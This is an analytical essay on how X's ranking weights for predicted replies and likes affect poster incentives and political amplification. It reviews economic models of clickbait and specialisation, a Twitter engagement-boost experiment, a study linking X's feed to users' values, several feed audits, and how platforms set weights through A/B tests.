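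More exploration encourages posters to aim for broad appeal instead of specialising. Hron and colleagues also found a strong link between exploration and the variety of content when they calculated equilibria for film and music data. Exploration may show people more kinds of post today while giving posters a reason to become more alike, so it is not a reliable way to diversify a feed.

Posters in this model know everything about the users and the system, and can place their content exactly where they want. Hron and colleagues call this full control perhaps the least realistic of their assumptions. In some cases the model also has no equilibrium unless posters randomise or make several kinds of content, so a real supply of posts might never settle.

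The results in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) depend on the cost of making content. Producers choose both a genre and a level of quality, and each user sees only the item that suits them best. A producer's profit is the number of users won minus the cost of production, which is the size of the item's vector raised to a power β. With a higher β, costs climb more steeply as the vector grows.

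With the same gardeners and football fans, consider an item that is as good for both groups as a specialised item is for one. Its vector is √2 times as long, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much. At β = 1 it costs 1.4 times as much for twice the audience, so it is cheaper per user than a specialised item. At β = 4 it costs four times as much, and specialising is cheaper per user. The costs per user are equal at β = 2, and Jagadeesan and colleagues find that producers must specialise at equilibrium above this point. Specialisation also reduces competition within each genre, so producers can make a profit, whereas without it their profits are zero.

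Neither model includes clickbait, because the system in each rewards content for suiting the user. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) let creators choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as sensational headlines. Both increase engagement, and tricks do so with less effort, but quality makes the user better off while tricks make the user worse off. Users reject any item that would leave them worse off than not using the platform, and the platform shows each user the most engaging item they would accept.

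Because users have this limit, a creator who uses more tricks must also add quality to keep users from leaving, so at equilibrium posts with more tricks also have higher quality. In the simplest case, a user's utility is quality minus tricks, engagement is quality plus tricks, and winning every user is worth 1 to a creator. If tricks are free, a creator can spend the whole 1 on one unit of quality and add one unit of tricks, for an engagement of 2. If tricks cost half as much as quality, the same spending buys only two thirds of a unit of each.

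When tricks take more effort, the highest quality that a creator would offer falls. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality people consume also falls if all users tolerate tricks equally. They suggest that publishing a ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, could raise quality because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

But the user in this example gains nothing from the extra quality, because creators add tricks until the tricks cancel it out. Competition between creators can thus drive users' net utility to zero, as too much moreishness did in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. If users are all alike and a post made with no effort would still be worth something to them, random recommendations are better for them, because creators then have no reason to use tricks and users keep that value.

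When users differ in how much they tolerate tricks, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator aims at one group and invests little. Random recommendations may do better or worse than engagement ranking, depending on how different the groups are. These differences also weaken the advice to publish the formula, since free tricks no longer guarantee high quality. The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, which is a serious limitation for a study of clickbait.

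Immorlica and colleagues tested the predicted link between quality and tricks on survey data from 1,730 Twitter users. They measured tricks by the anger readers perceived in a tweet and quality by its number of likes. The two measures had a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. Both correlations are weak, and likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. The same result would appear if anger attracted likes regardless of quality.

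*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models how the weights affect producers as a game. Two producers compete to be ranked first for one user, and each can put effort into drawing particular reactions. At equilibrium, the effort that goes into a reaction is proportional to its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. With X's August weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, producers would put ten times as much effort into drawing replies as likes if both were equally hard to provoke. If replies were four times as hard to provoke, the ratio would be 2.5.

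In this model, both producers put the same effort into manipulation, so it cancels out and the user sees the same ranking as before. Only the producers lose, by wasting their effort. This result assumes that manipulation is equally burdensome for both and doesn't change the value of their content. If one producer has fewer scruples about baiting people, or if bait makes posts worse, the user loses too.

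### What parties and publishers did

The best-known account of posters adapting to a new ranking concerns Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". A leaked Facebook document, quoted in *Choosing the Right Weights*, describes research in the European Union on how political parties reacted. The parties felt strongly that the change had "forced them to skew negative" in their posts, and according to the document, this led them towards more extreme policy positions. Hron and colleagues cite a report of more negative political messaging in Poland after the same change. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned in 2018 that Facebook was spreading divisive posts and so encouraging publishers to produce them.

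These accounts come from people with a stake. A party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own tone, and publishers wanted Facebook to send them more readers. The change affected all comparable parties, so nobody can say how negative parties' posts would have become without it. Still, parties are well placed to know why they changed their posts, and professional communicators watch their figures closely. There is good evidence that some posters deliberately adapted, but it doesn't show how much of the negativity on Facebook the ranking caused.

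Money can strengthen the incentive. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to both Spotify's algorithm and the way it pays them. X also shares revenue with some of the people who post there. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a penalty for users who ask for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. They would lose their place in the revenue programme, and X would consider suspending their accounts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X updates its engagement bait detection*).

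Bier also said that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in one payment cycle. The figure suggests that copying was common, although X compiled it and didn't say how many accounts were involved. It can't show how much the engagement weights contributed, because people may copy popular posts for money, a higher ranking or attention.

### Reactions as a reward for posting

Most people on social media earn nothing from their posts, but a reaction can be a reward. A platform needs people to keep posting, so it might want to show a post to someone who is likely to reply, even if that person would get more out of reading something else. Giving replies a high weight in the ranking could make this happen.

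Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2024), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, tested how strongly reactions encourage people to post. In September 2021, Twitter ran an experiment on about 4.9 million users who posted during the test period. It randomly chose a third of them and multiplied their tweets' ranking scores by 16 for two weeks. Twitter didn't yet show users how many views their tweets got, so the boosted users could notice only the extra reactions.

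Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group, so a 16-fold increase in score produced only 2.7 times as many reactions. The median was 8 in both groups, so the typical user gained almost nothing, and a small number of popular accounts received most of the increase. The researchers then compared the two groups' behaviour over the following two weeks.

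| Outcome | Control group average | Effect of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589 | +6.0 (1.0%) |
| Tweets written | 38.3 | +0.66 (1.7%) |
| Likes given to others | 145 | +2.4 (1.7%) |

People posted slightly more after getting more reactions. The estimate for tweets is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 0.1 to 1.2 extra tweets. Most users hardly responded. The researchers estimate that one additional reaction would lead the most responsive 1% of users to spend 2.4 more minutes on Twitter over two weeks, compared with 0.12 minutes for everyone else. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and to use Twitter less regularly.

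It is uncertain how many extra tweets each reaction prompts. Dividing the 0.66 extra tweets by the 456 extra reactions gives 0.0015 tweets per reaction. When the researchers estimated each user's response separately, the average was 0.042, or 28 times as much. The simple division probably gives too much influence to popular accounts, whose owners may not notice one more like among thousands. For a platform that wants to keep people posting, the same reaction may be worth far more when it goes to someone who rarely gets any, but a fixed weight doesn't reflect this difference.

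The results can't be scaled up to a whole platform, because the boosted users made up only about 0.8% of Twitter's active users and a boost for everyone would cancel out. The experiment also measured how much people posted, not what they posted. Earlier studies that the researchers cite disagree about the effect on content. Reddit users who received awards later wrote posts similar to the ones that had won, but a study of an image-sharing site found the opposite.

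The experiment also counted likes, retweets and replies together, so it can't show whether a reply encourages people more than a like does. If replies do encourage people more, part of a high reply weight might reflect their value to the poster. Suppose X judged that a reply was worth 1 to the person who writes it and 4 to the person who receives it. A weight of 5 would then be reasonable even if readers got little out of replying, but it would be a poor measure of what X thinks readers enjoy. A hostile reply counts the same in the formula but may discourage the poster.

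X's extra weight for replies between people who follow each other may have been partly for the benefit of posters. When Bier announced that X would show people's posts to more of their mutual followers, he explained that friends had been missing from the replies, which had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers. In a later statement quoted by 404 Media, he gave a reason that concerned readers, saying that X had boosted the reply prediction for friends' posts because angry replies were leading people to see more ragebait. If both statements concern the same change, as seems likely, the change had two purposes, and nobody could have inferred either from the number in the code.

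### X's labels for posts that fish for replies

Cutting the reply weight would discourage people from begging for replies, but it would penalise posts that start real conversations just as much. The labels that X introduced in late 2026 address this case of adversarial Goodhart more selectively. They appeared in its public code on 19 November and cover posts that push people to reply, share or click. A spam check based on Grok applies them to accounts of any size.

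X has a label that cancels the credit a post gets for predicted replies. Similar labels cancel the credit for predicted clicks and for predicted shares, including direct messages and copied links. A labelled post can still gain from its other predicted reactions.

X initially added the labels switched off. By early December, it was looking them up for the top 200 candidates each time it built a feed, although the public code still lacked the final switch. X would have little reason to look up labels it ignores, so the repair may well be live. But X could also be recording what the labels would do before letting them affect anyone's feed. The public code shows the labels and the lookup, but not whether baited replies have stopped counting.

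If the switch is on, the effect on a labelled post is large. Suppose a post written to solicit replies has a 6% chance of a reply and a 4% chance of a like from a given viewer. With the August weights, it scores 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. An ordinary post with a 1% chance of a reply and the same chance of a like scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Halving the reply weight would lower the scores to 0.17 and 0.045, with the first post still well ahead. The label removes the first post's entire reply term, so its score falls to 0.02 and the ordinary post ranks first.

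The labels discourage baiting only if X catches most of it. In this example, begging makes a reply six times as likely. If exposure were proportional to score, begging would still increase a post's average exposure unless X labelled more than five in six of those posts. X could also mislabel a sincere question, such as a gardener asking which trowel to buy, and remove its reply term. Without the classifier's prompts, outsiders can't check how X distinguishes baiting from sincere questions.

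X also has separate labels, lasting 30 days, for replies that look like spam, such as gibberish, AI-written filler and answers posted within seconds. In early December it changed the rules so that these labels no longer apply when people answer someone who has replied to them. A week earlier, a test in X's code had not exempted such exchanges. The change protects people who answer their readers, whether to be friendly or to gain reach.

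Posters can also draw replies without asking for them. Someone who names the wrong capital of Australia will probably get plenty of corrections, and a classifier that detects requests for replies may not flag the post because the error can pass for an honest mistake.

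## Whether the reply weight explains what X's feed amplifies

In August 2026, Epstein and colleagues reported that X's ranking tends to promote posts that clash with users' own values, and suggested that the high weight on replies was one reason. Their explanation is a more careful version of the claim that X optimises for argument, and is easier to test because they published figures on what people followed, what the feed promoted and what people replied to.

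### Users' values and the feed's choices

The researchers recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" and "Following" feeds. Participants also completed a values survey based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

The theory has 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement, tradition and hedonism. It arranges them in a circle to show which support each other and which are in tension (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, 2026). Achievement, which is about oneself, is opposite caring, which is about other people. Epstein and colleagues used a language model, trained on human judgements, to label the values each post expressed.

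The study measured amplification within the inventory by testing which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. It excluded posts from unfollowed accounts, so X's search for those posts can't directly explain the results.

The feed favoured posts expressing what Schwartz calls conservation, a group of values that includes tradition, security and obedience to rules. Conservation had a coefficient of 0.133, compared with 0.034 for openness to change. The coefficient was negative for self-enhancement (−0.036), which covers values such as achievement and dominance, and for self-transcendence (−0.054), which covers caring, concern for humanity and the preservation of nature.

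The researchers then compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking by amplification. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was −0.150, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.169 to −0.132. The same comparison with the values in people's inventories gave 0.302, so people generally follow accounts whose posts fit their values. Democrats and Republicans didn't differ in this respect.

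Both correlations are modest. In two unrelated rankings of 19 values, a value's positions typically differ by about 7.7 places. The typical difference was 6.5 places between users' values and their inventories, and 8.3 places between users' values and amplification. The feed therefore tended to amplify values that users ranked lower, but its order was far from the reverse of theirs.

The table gives the average correlation with users' own values for each party.

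| Compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the feed amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What the feed amplified, in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users thought the feed amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| What users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| What users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| What users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The replication, which followed a plan registered in advance, gave a similar result for Democrats, but the figure for Republicans went from slightly negative to slightly positive. The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans. Users of both parties thought the feed suited their values better than it did.

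X's system could have produced the gap between the parties even if it treated them the same. The paper describes one amplification coefficient for each value, so it seems to compare everyone with the same ranking. If so, a feed that favoured posts about security and tradition for all users would look better aligned for people who care more about those values. The gap could then exist even if Democrats and Republicans replied to the same posts.

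Other evidence suggests that X's ranking has little relation to users' values, rather than going against them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Epstein and colleagues, let people set how much each value should count and then re-ranked their feeds to match. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the new order and X's order was 0.06, which means that, on average, the two rankings put 53% of pairs of posts in the same order and 47% in opposite orders. However, this experiment compared ways of ordering a feed, while Epstein and colleagues studied which posts from followed accounts got into it.

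### How replies could cause the mismatch

To look for an explanation, Epstein and colleagues examined how people engaged with the posts they saw. People in both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Their replies followed this pattern less closely, and Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that clashed with their values.

The researchers point out that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, although replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. They suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X's model learns to predict more such replies. The high weight would then move similar posts up the feed, where they would draw still more replies. Republicans would be less affected because they see and reply to more posts that fit their values.

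Suppose a Democrat has a 6% chance of liking a friend's post about a food bank and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. She has a 1% chance of liking a post by a politician she can't stand and a 0.4% chance of replying to it. Counting only likes and replies, the food bank post scores 0.0435 under the 2023 weights and the politician's post scores 0.059, so the politician's post ranks first. Under the August 2026 weights, the food bank post ranks first, with a score of 0.035 to the politician's 0.025.

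If she replies to a few such posts anyway, the model might raise its estimate of the chance that she replies to the politician's next post to 0.7%. That post would then score 0.04 with the August weights and rank above the food bank's. A lower reply weight can therefore delay this feedback without preventing it.

The researchers present this as a theory consistent with their results, and say that future work must test whether replies cause the mismatch. Epstein also told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

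Stanford HAI's article described the findings less cautiously. It claimed that people engage more with posts they disagree with, but in the study this could be true only of replies by Democrats. Likes and reposts, which made up the other 93.2% of recorded engagement, fitted users' values. The article also describes an algorithm that drifts further from what people care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour. The study can't support that claim because it didn't measure how feeds changed over time.

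### Whether replies outweigh likes

The reply weight can explain what X's feed amplifies only if it is high enough to make up for how rare replies are. A rough check is to multiply each reaction's share of recorded engagement by its weight, treating everything other than a reply as a like.

| Weights used | Replies | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 | 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6 |
| August 2026 | 6.8 × 5 = 34.0 | 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6 |

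Replies contribute about twice as much as likes with the 2023 weights, but about a quarter less than likes with the August 2026 weights. Replies and likes would contribute equally at a reply weight of about 6.9, so which contributes more depends on the weights X was using when the researchers collected the feeds.

Nobody outside X knows whether the reply weight explains what the feed amplifies. The ratio of 27 comes from documentation that Twitter published in 2023, about a year and a half before the study, and platforms change their weights often. The August 2026 weights are even further from the study in time, and X published them only four days before the paper appeared. Epstein and colleagues therefore had little choice but to use the older ratio, although the file behind "up to 27 times" had been superseded by the time the paper came out.

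Treating the other reactions as likes makes little difference, although some were reposts, which have a weight of 1 instead of 0.5. With the 2023 weights, about 97% of the other reactions would have to be reposts to contribute as much as replies. With the August weights, the other reactions already contribute more than replies, and counting reposts would only widen the gap. X gives extra weight to replies between people who follow each other, which could put replies back ahead if it applied to more than about 12% of replies, but it doesn't apply to arguments with strangers.

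A more serious problem is that the formula uses predicted probabilities, and shares of past engagement are only a rough substitute for these. There are several reasons:

- People can react only to posts they see. X had already selected those posts, partly because it expected reactions to them, whereas the model makes predictions for every candidate.
- The shares combine many people's behaviour. Someone who never replies will have a reply term close to zero whatever the weight, while a frequent arguer may have a very large one.
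- The researchers recorded only likes, reposts and replies. The 2023 formula also counted profile clicks, replies that the author answers and negative feedback. A post that makes someone angry enough to reply may also make them more likely to mute its author.

Which reaction most affects the order of posts depends on how much each term varies between posts, so even perfect averages wouldn't settle it. Suppose the like term typically varies by 20% of its average and the reply term by 100%. With the August weights, those variations are about 9 and 34 in the units of the table. If the two terms are uncorrelated, replies account for 93% of the variance in scores, even though likes contribute more on average. The August figures therefore weaken the argument from the ratio of 27, but they don't refute the theory.

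### How much the reply data can show

The researchers recorded reactions for 24 hours after collecting the feeds. Their data cover 1,023 participants, a larger group than the main sample of 715, and include 31,536 views but only 961 likes, reposts and replies. These reactions came from 149 people, about 15% of the participants.

If 6.8% of those 961 reactions were replies, there were about 65 replies. The analysis divides them between the parties and uses them to estimate how 19 values affect the chance of a reply. A few people who reply often, arguing about one news story, could change the results considerably.

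Averaging over many users may not remove this uncertainty. If the study compares every Democrat with the same estimated pattern of replies, an error in that pattern affects every comparison. The correlations for replies, −0.070 and 0.056, are also close to zero. They are far enough from the correlations for likes and reposts to be reasonable evidence that replies fit users' values less well, but they are weak evidence that Democrats' replies go against their values.

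The size of the mismatch is also hard to explain with replies alone. Among Democrats, the correlation with users' values was −0.229 for amplification and −0.070 for replies, while likes and reposts were clearly positive. Rank correlations don't combine in a simple way, but a feed that learned from a mixture of these three reactions would probably fit users' values better than the replies did. Repeated feedback might have made the mismatch larger over time, but the study has no measurements from before the recruits installed the extension that could show this.

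The results for Republicans are also hard to explain. Their likes, reposts and replies all matched their values to some extent, yet the main study found a slightly negative correlation between their values and what the feed amplified. The replication found a positive correlation, which is consistent with their reactions. But if the main result is right, something other than these reactions must have made the feed less aligned with Republicans' values.

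Reactions people had after the researchers collected their feeds can't have caused what was in those feeds. They can only indicate how the same people had probably behaved before.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

X's model learns from all users, so a user's feed may reflect other people's tastes. Epstein and colleagues found that the total likes, reposts and replies on the posts in users' inventories matched those users' values less well than the users' own likes and reposts did. The totals also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', which the researchers attribute to how much of the engagement on X goes to posts that express Republican values.

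If the model predicts that almost any user is more likely to like a widely liked post, such posts could rank higher in a Democrat's feed without any angry replies. Lowering the reply weight would then do little to reduce the mismatch, and might increase it by giving predicted likes more influence.

Epstein gave 404 Media two possible reasons for the difference between the parties. X may have more right-wing content, or Democrats may engage more often with posts they disagree with. Supply alone can't explain the result, because the study compared posts within each person's inventory and so accounted for how common each value was there. But a large supply of right-wing posts, and a large audience for them, could still affect the model's predictions for posts by accounts that Democrats follow.

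The values a post expresses may also be a proxy for its topic. The researchers collected the feeds during a presidential campaign, when posts about crime, the border and election rules were presumably common. Such posts are likely to express security or obedience to rules, and the feed might have promoted them because they were news. A Democratic senator's post about election security could count as misaligned with the values of a Democrat who ranks security low, even if she agrees with all of it.

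Alternatively, the feed may have amplified certain accounts rather than certain reactions. If paying subscribers expressed conservation values more often than other users, and X still boosted their posts in 2024 as it had in 2023, those values would have gained exposure regardless of the reply weight.

The best evidence for the reply theory comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, according to 404 Media. Bier would have seen data that outsiders haven't. However, posts that make people angry aren't the same as posts that clash with their values, and a statement about X's feed in 2026 may not apply to 2024.

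### Three other studies of the ranking

If the reply theory is right, other studies of the feed should find signs of it. Three studies used different methods and collected their data in 2023, closer to the release of the weights with the 27-to-1 ratio: the survey by Milli and colleagues, the feed experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, and *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023).

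| Study | Participants | Data from 2023 | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | 806 US users | February | Ranked and chronological tweets for the same person |
| Bouchaud and colleagues | 463 volunteers | January to April | Followed accounts' tweets that appeared on screen and all their tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 US users | July to September | People randomly assigned to a ranked or chronological feed |

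Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, showing the user both sets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17 standard deviations).

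These results fit the idea that a high reply weight promotes posts people argue about, but they would also fit a ranking based only on likes, if angry tweets attract more likes. After reading the ranked tweets, users reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious, and also slightly happier, which suggests that the ranking favoured emotional posts of several kinds.

Each person saw both sets, so differences between people can't explain the results. The comparison gives good evidence about the ranked feed as a whole, including retrieval, but it doesn't vary any weight. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, which matters for a theory about party differences.

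**Toxic tweets and reply rates.** Bouchaud and colleagues recruited volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter. They offered each one a report on the political diversity of their feed, which probably attracted people with an interest in politics. A browser extension recorded the tweets that appeared on participants' desktop screens, and the researchers downloaded what many of the followed accounts had published. They defined amplification as

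amplification = (share of the group's tweets displayed ÷ share of all followed accounts' tweets displayed − 1) × 100%

An amplification ratio of 1.5 is therefore expressed as 50%. Toxic tweets, meaning those with insults, threats or obscenities, were amplified by 48.7%. They made up about 2.2% of what followed accounts published, so the ranking raised their share to roughly 3.3%.

Toxic tweets got more than twice as many replies per view as other tweets, which is what the reply theory predicts. But they also got more than twice as many likes per view, so we can't tell from this result which reaction was responsible.

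Amplification at first increased with a tweet's reply rate, but tweets with the highest reply rates, above 1.67%, appeared 97.4% less often than expected from their number. This looks like strong evidence that the feed did not reward replies. The researchers suggest that Twitter favoured new content over tweets that were already popular.

A high reply rate may also result from low exposure. A tweet that reaches only 50 people, most of them friends of the author, has a rate of 2% after a single reply, while the same tweet shown to 50,000 strangers may get 100 replies and a rate of only 0.2%. The tweets with the highest rates could therefore include many that Twitter had hardly shown to anyone. The researchers calculated the rates weeks after the tweets appeared, so the rates already reflected how widely Twitter had shown each tweet. A prediction of whether one viewer will reply also differs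 from the reply rate among everyone who saw the tweet.

The study's results for French politics don't fully match the American results. The ranking amplified tweets from like-minded accounts by about 21% for left and centre-left participants and 22% for those on the far left. It reduced them by about 24% for the 33 participants on the centre-right. The samples are small, and political agreement isn't the same as shared values, but these figures don't suggest that the ranking mainly showed left-wing users posts from their opponents.

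Like the survey by Milli and colleagues, this audit concerns the ranking as a whole. It separates ranking from supply better than a comparison with a few recent tweets does, because it covers what followed accounts published over about two weeks. But the participants chose to take part and used desktop computers, and Bouchaud and colleagues acknowledge that many other factors could have affected the results. The audit measured the association between toxic tweets and exposure, but did not test what would have happened with a different reply weight.

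Of the three studies, Gauthier and colleagues' has the strongest design for showing how the feed affects people, because it assigned feeds at random. Switching people from the chronological to the ranked feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made political attitudes more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on attitudes, and neither switch clearly changed hostility between the parties.

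Because the experiment switched the whole algorithm on or off, it can't show how much the reply weight contributed. But Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to compare the posts that some participants would see in each feed. The table shows the average totals per post, counted across all users of the platform.

| Average per post | Ranked feed | Chronological feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
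| Likes | 13,212 | 2,781 | 4.8 |
| Reposts | 1,836 | 453 | 4.1 |
| Comments | 722 | 145 | 5.0 |

The ranked feed had 5.5 comments per 100 likes, almost the same as the 5.2 in the chronological feed. If the ranking strongly favoured replies over likes, we might expect it to select posts with more comments per like. The averages depend heavily on a few very popular posts, but the medians show no such preference either. They were 56 comments and 933 likes per post in the ranked feed, and 3 comments and 40 likes in the chronological one.

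This is only mild evidence against the reply theory, because the formula uses each viewer's own chance of replying. A post can attract angry replies from one group and many likes from another, and the totals would not show that split. They do suggest that the ranked feed mostly selected popular posts, not posts that were unusually good at drawing comments.

The political content of the feeds supports part of Epstein and colleagues' findings. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of political posts in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2% and 52.4%. The ranking therefore increased the share of conservative posts more for Democrats, although over 90% of the political posts they saw were still not conservative.

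X's ranking promoted posts by political activists on the user's own side more strongly than posts by activists on the other side, both for Democrats and for Republicans and independents as a combined group. If angry replies to opponents were the main influence on the feed, opposing activists would be expected to benefit most.

The experiment also raises a problem for any study that uses the inventory as its baseline, because the ranking changed the inventory itself. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and kept following them. As a result, their chronological feeds would have contained a share of posts by conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the comparison group's.

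Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may follow accounts they first saw there. Epstein and colleagues would count those accounts' posts as part of the baseline, and so could underestimate the algorithm's total effect. The correlation of 0.302 between people's values and their inventories may also partly reflect the ranking's past influence.

### How to test the reply weight itself

None of these studies changed the reply weight while keeping everything else the same. X could do this by randomly assigning users a reply weight of 13.5, 5 or 0 and comparing the values in their feeds. If the mismatch for Democrats shrank as the weight fell, that would strongly support the reply theory. If it stayed the same, popularity, boosts or the subjects of posts would be more likely explanations. The test would have to run long enough for the model to learn from the new reactions, because the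 theory depends on feedback.

Li and Gao's simulation comes closest to such a test. It included a run with half the reply weight, but it didn't measure users' values or retrain the model.

Outsiders could also use changes that X makes for its own reasons, such as the increase in the like weight between August and early December 2026. If the basic reply weight stayed at 5, the weight of a predicted reply fell from 10 times that of a predicted like to about 7 times. Researchers who collected the same people's feeds throughout that period could check whether the feeds came to fit Democrats' values better.

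But they would have trouble attributing any improvement to the weights. Mick counted 211 changed files and about 15,000 new lines of code in one release in early December. The period also included the midterm elections, which would have changed what people posted and replied to.

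## How platforms choose weights and for what purpose

The fifth step is to infer X's aims from its formula, which rewards predicted replies, and conclude that X wants replies. Whether that follows depends partly on how the weights were chosen. The weights would be a fair guide to managers' aims if managers set them by writing down how much they valued each reaction. But if they tried various numbers and kept the ones that brought people back to the app, a weight of 5 for replies might only mean that 5 did this better than 3 or 8.

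### Choosing weights by experiment

Platforms tend to choose weights by trying out different values. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli and colleagues explain that employees, typically from both product and engineering teams, choose the weights using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. Ten possible values for each of ten weights would give ten billion combinations, so employees have to decide which few to test.

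In a typical round, a team proposes new weights, gives each version to a random group of users and compares the groups a few weeks later. The team looks for an improvement in a main measure such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back, and rejects any version that exceeds the limits it has set on harm. The results might look like these invented ones, which show changes relative to the current weight of 5.

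| Reply weight | Users still active after four weeks | Time per day | Posts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.05% | −0.4% | −3% |
| 8 | +0.10% | +0.3% | +1% |
| 12 | +0.15% | +0.9% | +6% |

A company that wants retention and tolerates up to 2% more reports will choose a reply weight of 8. With a limit of 10% it will choose 12, and if it mainly wants fewer reports it will choose 3. It can make this choice without judging how much a reply is worth. The best reply weight also depends on the other weights, so a later change to the like weight could make 8 the wrong choice.

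Companies often use retention as their main measure because it is closer to what they want than clicks are. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* came out of a workshop where 18 people, including representatives of seven major platforms, sought agreement on 20 propositions about ranking. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. They also concluded that retention can rise further when a platform adds other signals, such as estimates of a post's quality and users' survey answers about individual posts.

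The participants' agreement is valuable because they could draw on experiments that companies rarely publish. But the paper argues for wider use of such signals, and people who spend a day discussing them may be more hopeful about them than their colleagues are. If the participants are right, even a company that cares only about retention has a reason to ask users what they value. A survey term in a platform's formula would then not prove that the platform cares about users' welfare.

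To use a survey in ranking, a platform asks some users about particular posts, trains a model to predict the answers and adds the prediction to the ranking formula with its own weight. Few people answer surveys, so this model has much less training data than one that predicts likes. The workshop paper lists the quantity and quality of data among the main barriers to using these signals at scale.

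A/B tests also detect some effects much more easily than others. Suppose 80% of users return in a given week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points in that share, at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about 2.5 million users in each group, which a large platform has. Measuring satisfaction or hostility requires a survey, and with 5,000 respondents in each group, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect is about 0.056 standard deviations. Detecting the fall of 0.03 standard deviations in political hostility that Stray and colleagues reported would take about 17,000 respondents in each group, unless the researchers also used people's earlier answers to reduce the noise.

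The workshop participants also found that changes to ranking seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect. A team could therefore set a limit on harm to these outcomes in good faith and still approve a series of slightly harmful changes. If the effects are additive, ten undetected losses of 0.03 standard deviations would total 0.3.

X can run such tests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a mechanism in the August code that sorts each pair of post and viewer into one of 100 fixed groups, so that X can withhold some pairs for an experiment. By default, it withholds none. The code also places any survey about the feed in slot 12. Neither the mechanism nor the survey slot explains why a reply has a weight of 5.

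### What a good weight depends on

Milli and colleagues work out which weights a platform should choose if it knows what it wants. They consider three properties of each reaction:

- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely the user is to react this way to a better post than to a worse one. People click on good and bad posts alike, but mostly like the good ones.
- **Noise** is how much the prediction would vary if the model had learned from a different sample of data. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on their ratings, because it had far more viewing data.
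- **Strategy-robustness** is how hard it is for posters to provoke the reaction without improving the post. YouTube put less emphasis on views and more on likes and dislikes to discourage clickbait titles.

In their model of two competing producers, one has the more valuable item, and the user's utility is the probability that this item ranks first. If the errors in different predictions are independent and normally distributed, the best weights for the user satisfy

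weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction error

A reaction that tracks value well can therefore be one that should get a small weight, if it is hard to predict. Suppose a user is 4 percentage points more likely to share the better of two posts, and 2 percentage points more likely to like it. Sharing is then twice as value-faithful as liking. But the prediction errors for shares have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 1 for likes. The formula divides value-faithfulness by the variance of the errors, so shares get a weight of 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 and likes get 2 ÷ 1 = 2.

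| Weights | Chance that the better post comes first |
|---|---|
| Likes have eight times the weight of shares (optimal) | 94% |
| Likes only | 92% |
| Shares have twice the weight of likes | 81% |
| Shares only | 76% |

A designer who considers a share a better sign of value than a like should still give it an eighth of the weight. Someone who took the weights as a measure of how much the designer values each action would get the designer's opinion backwards. If X collected more data on shares and halved the errors, the best weight for shares would quadruple, even though X's view of sharing hadn't changed.

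The formula also corrects for rarity, much as X describes. If one reaction's probabilities and errors are all a tenth as large as another's, the rarer reaction gets ten times the weight.

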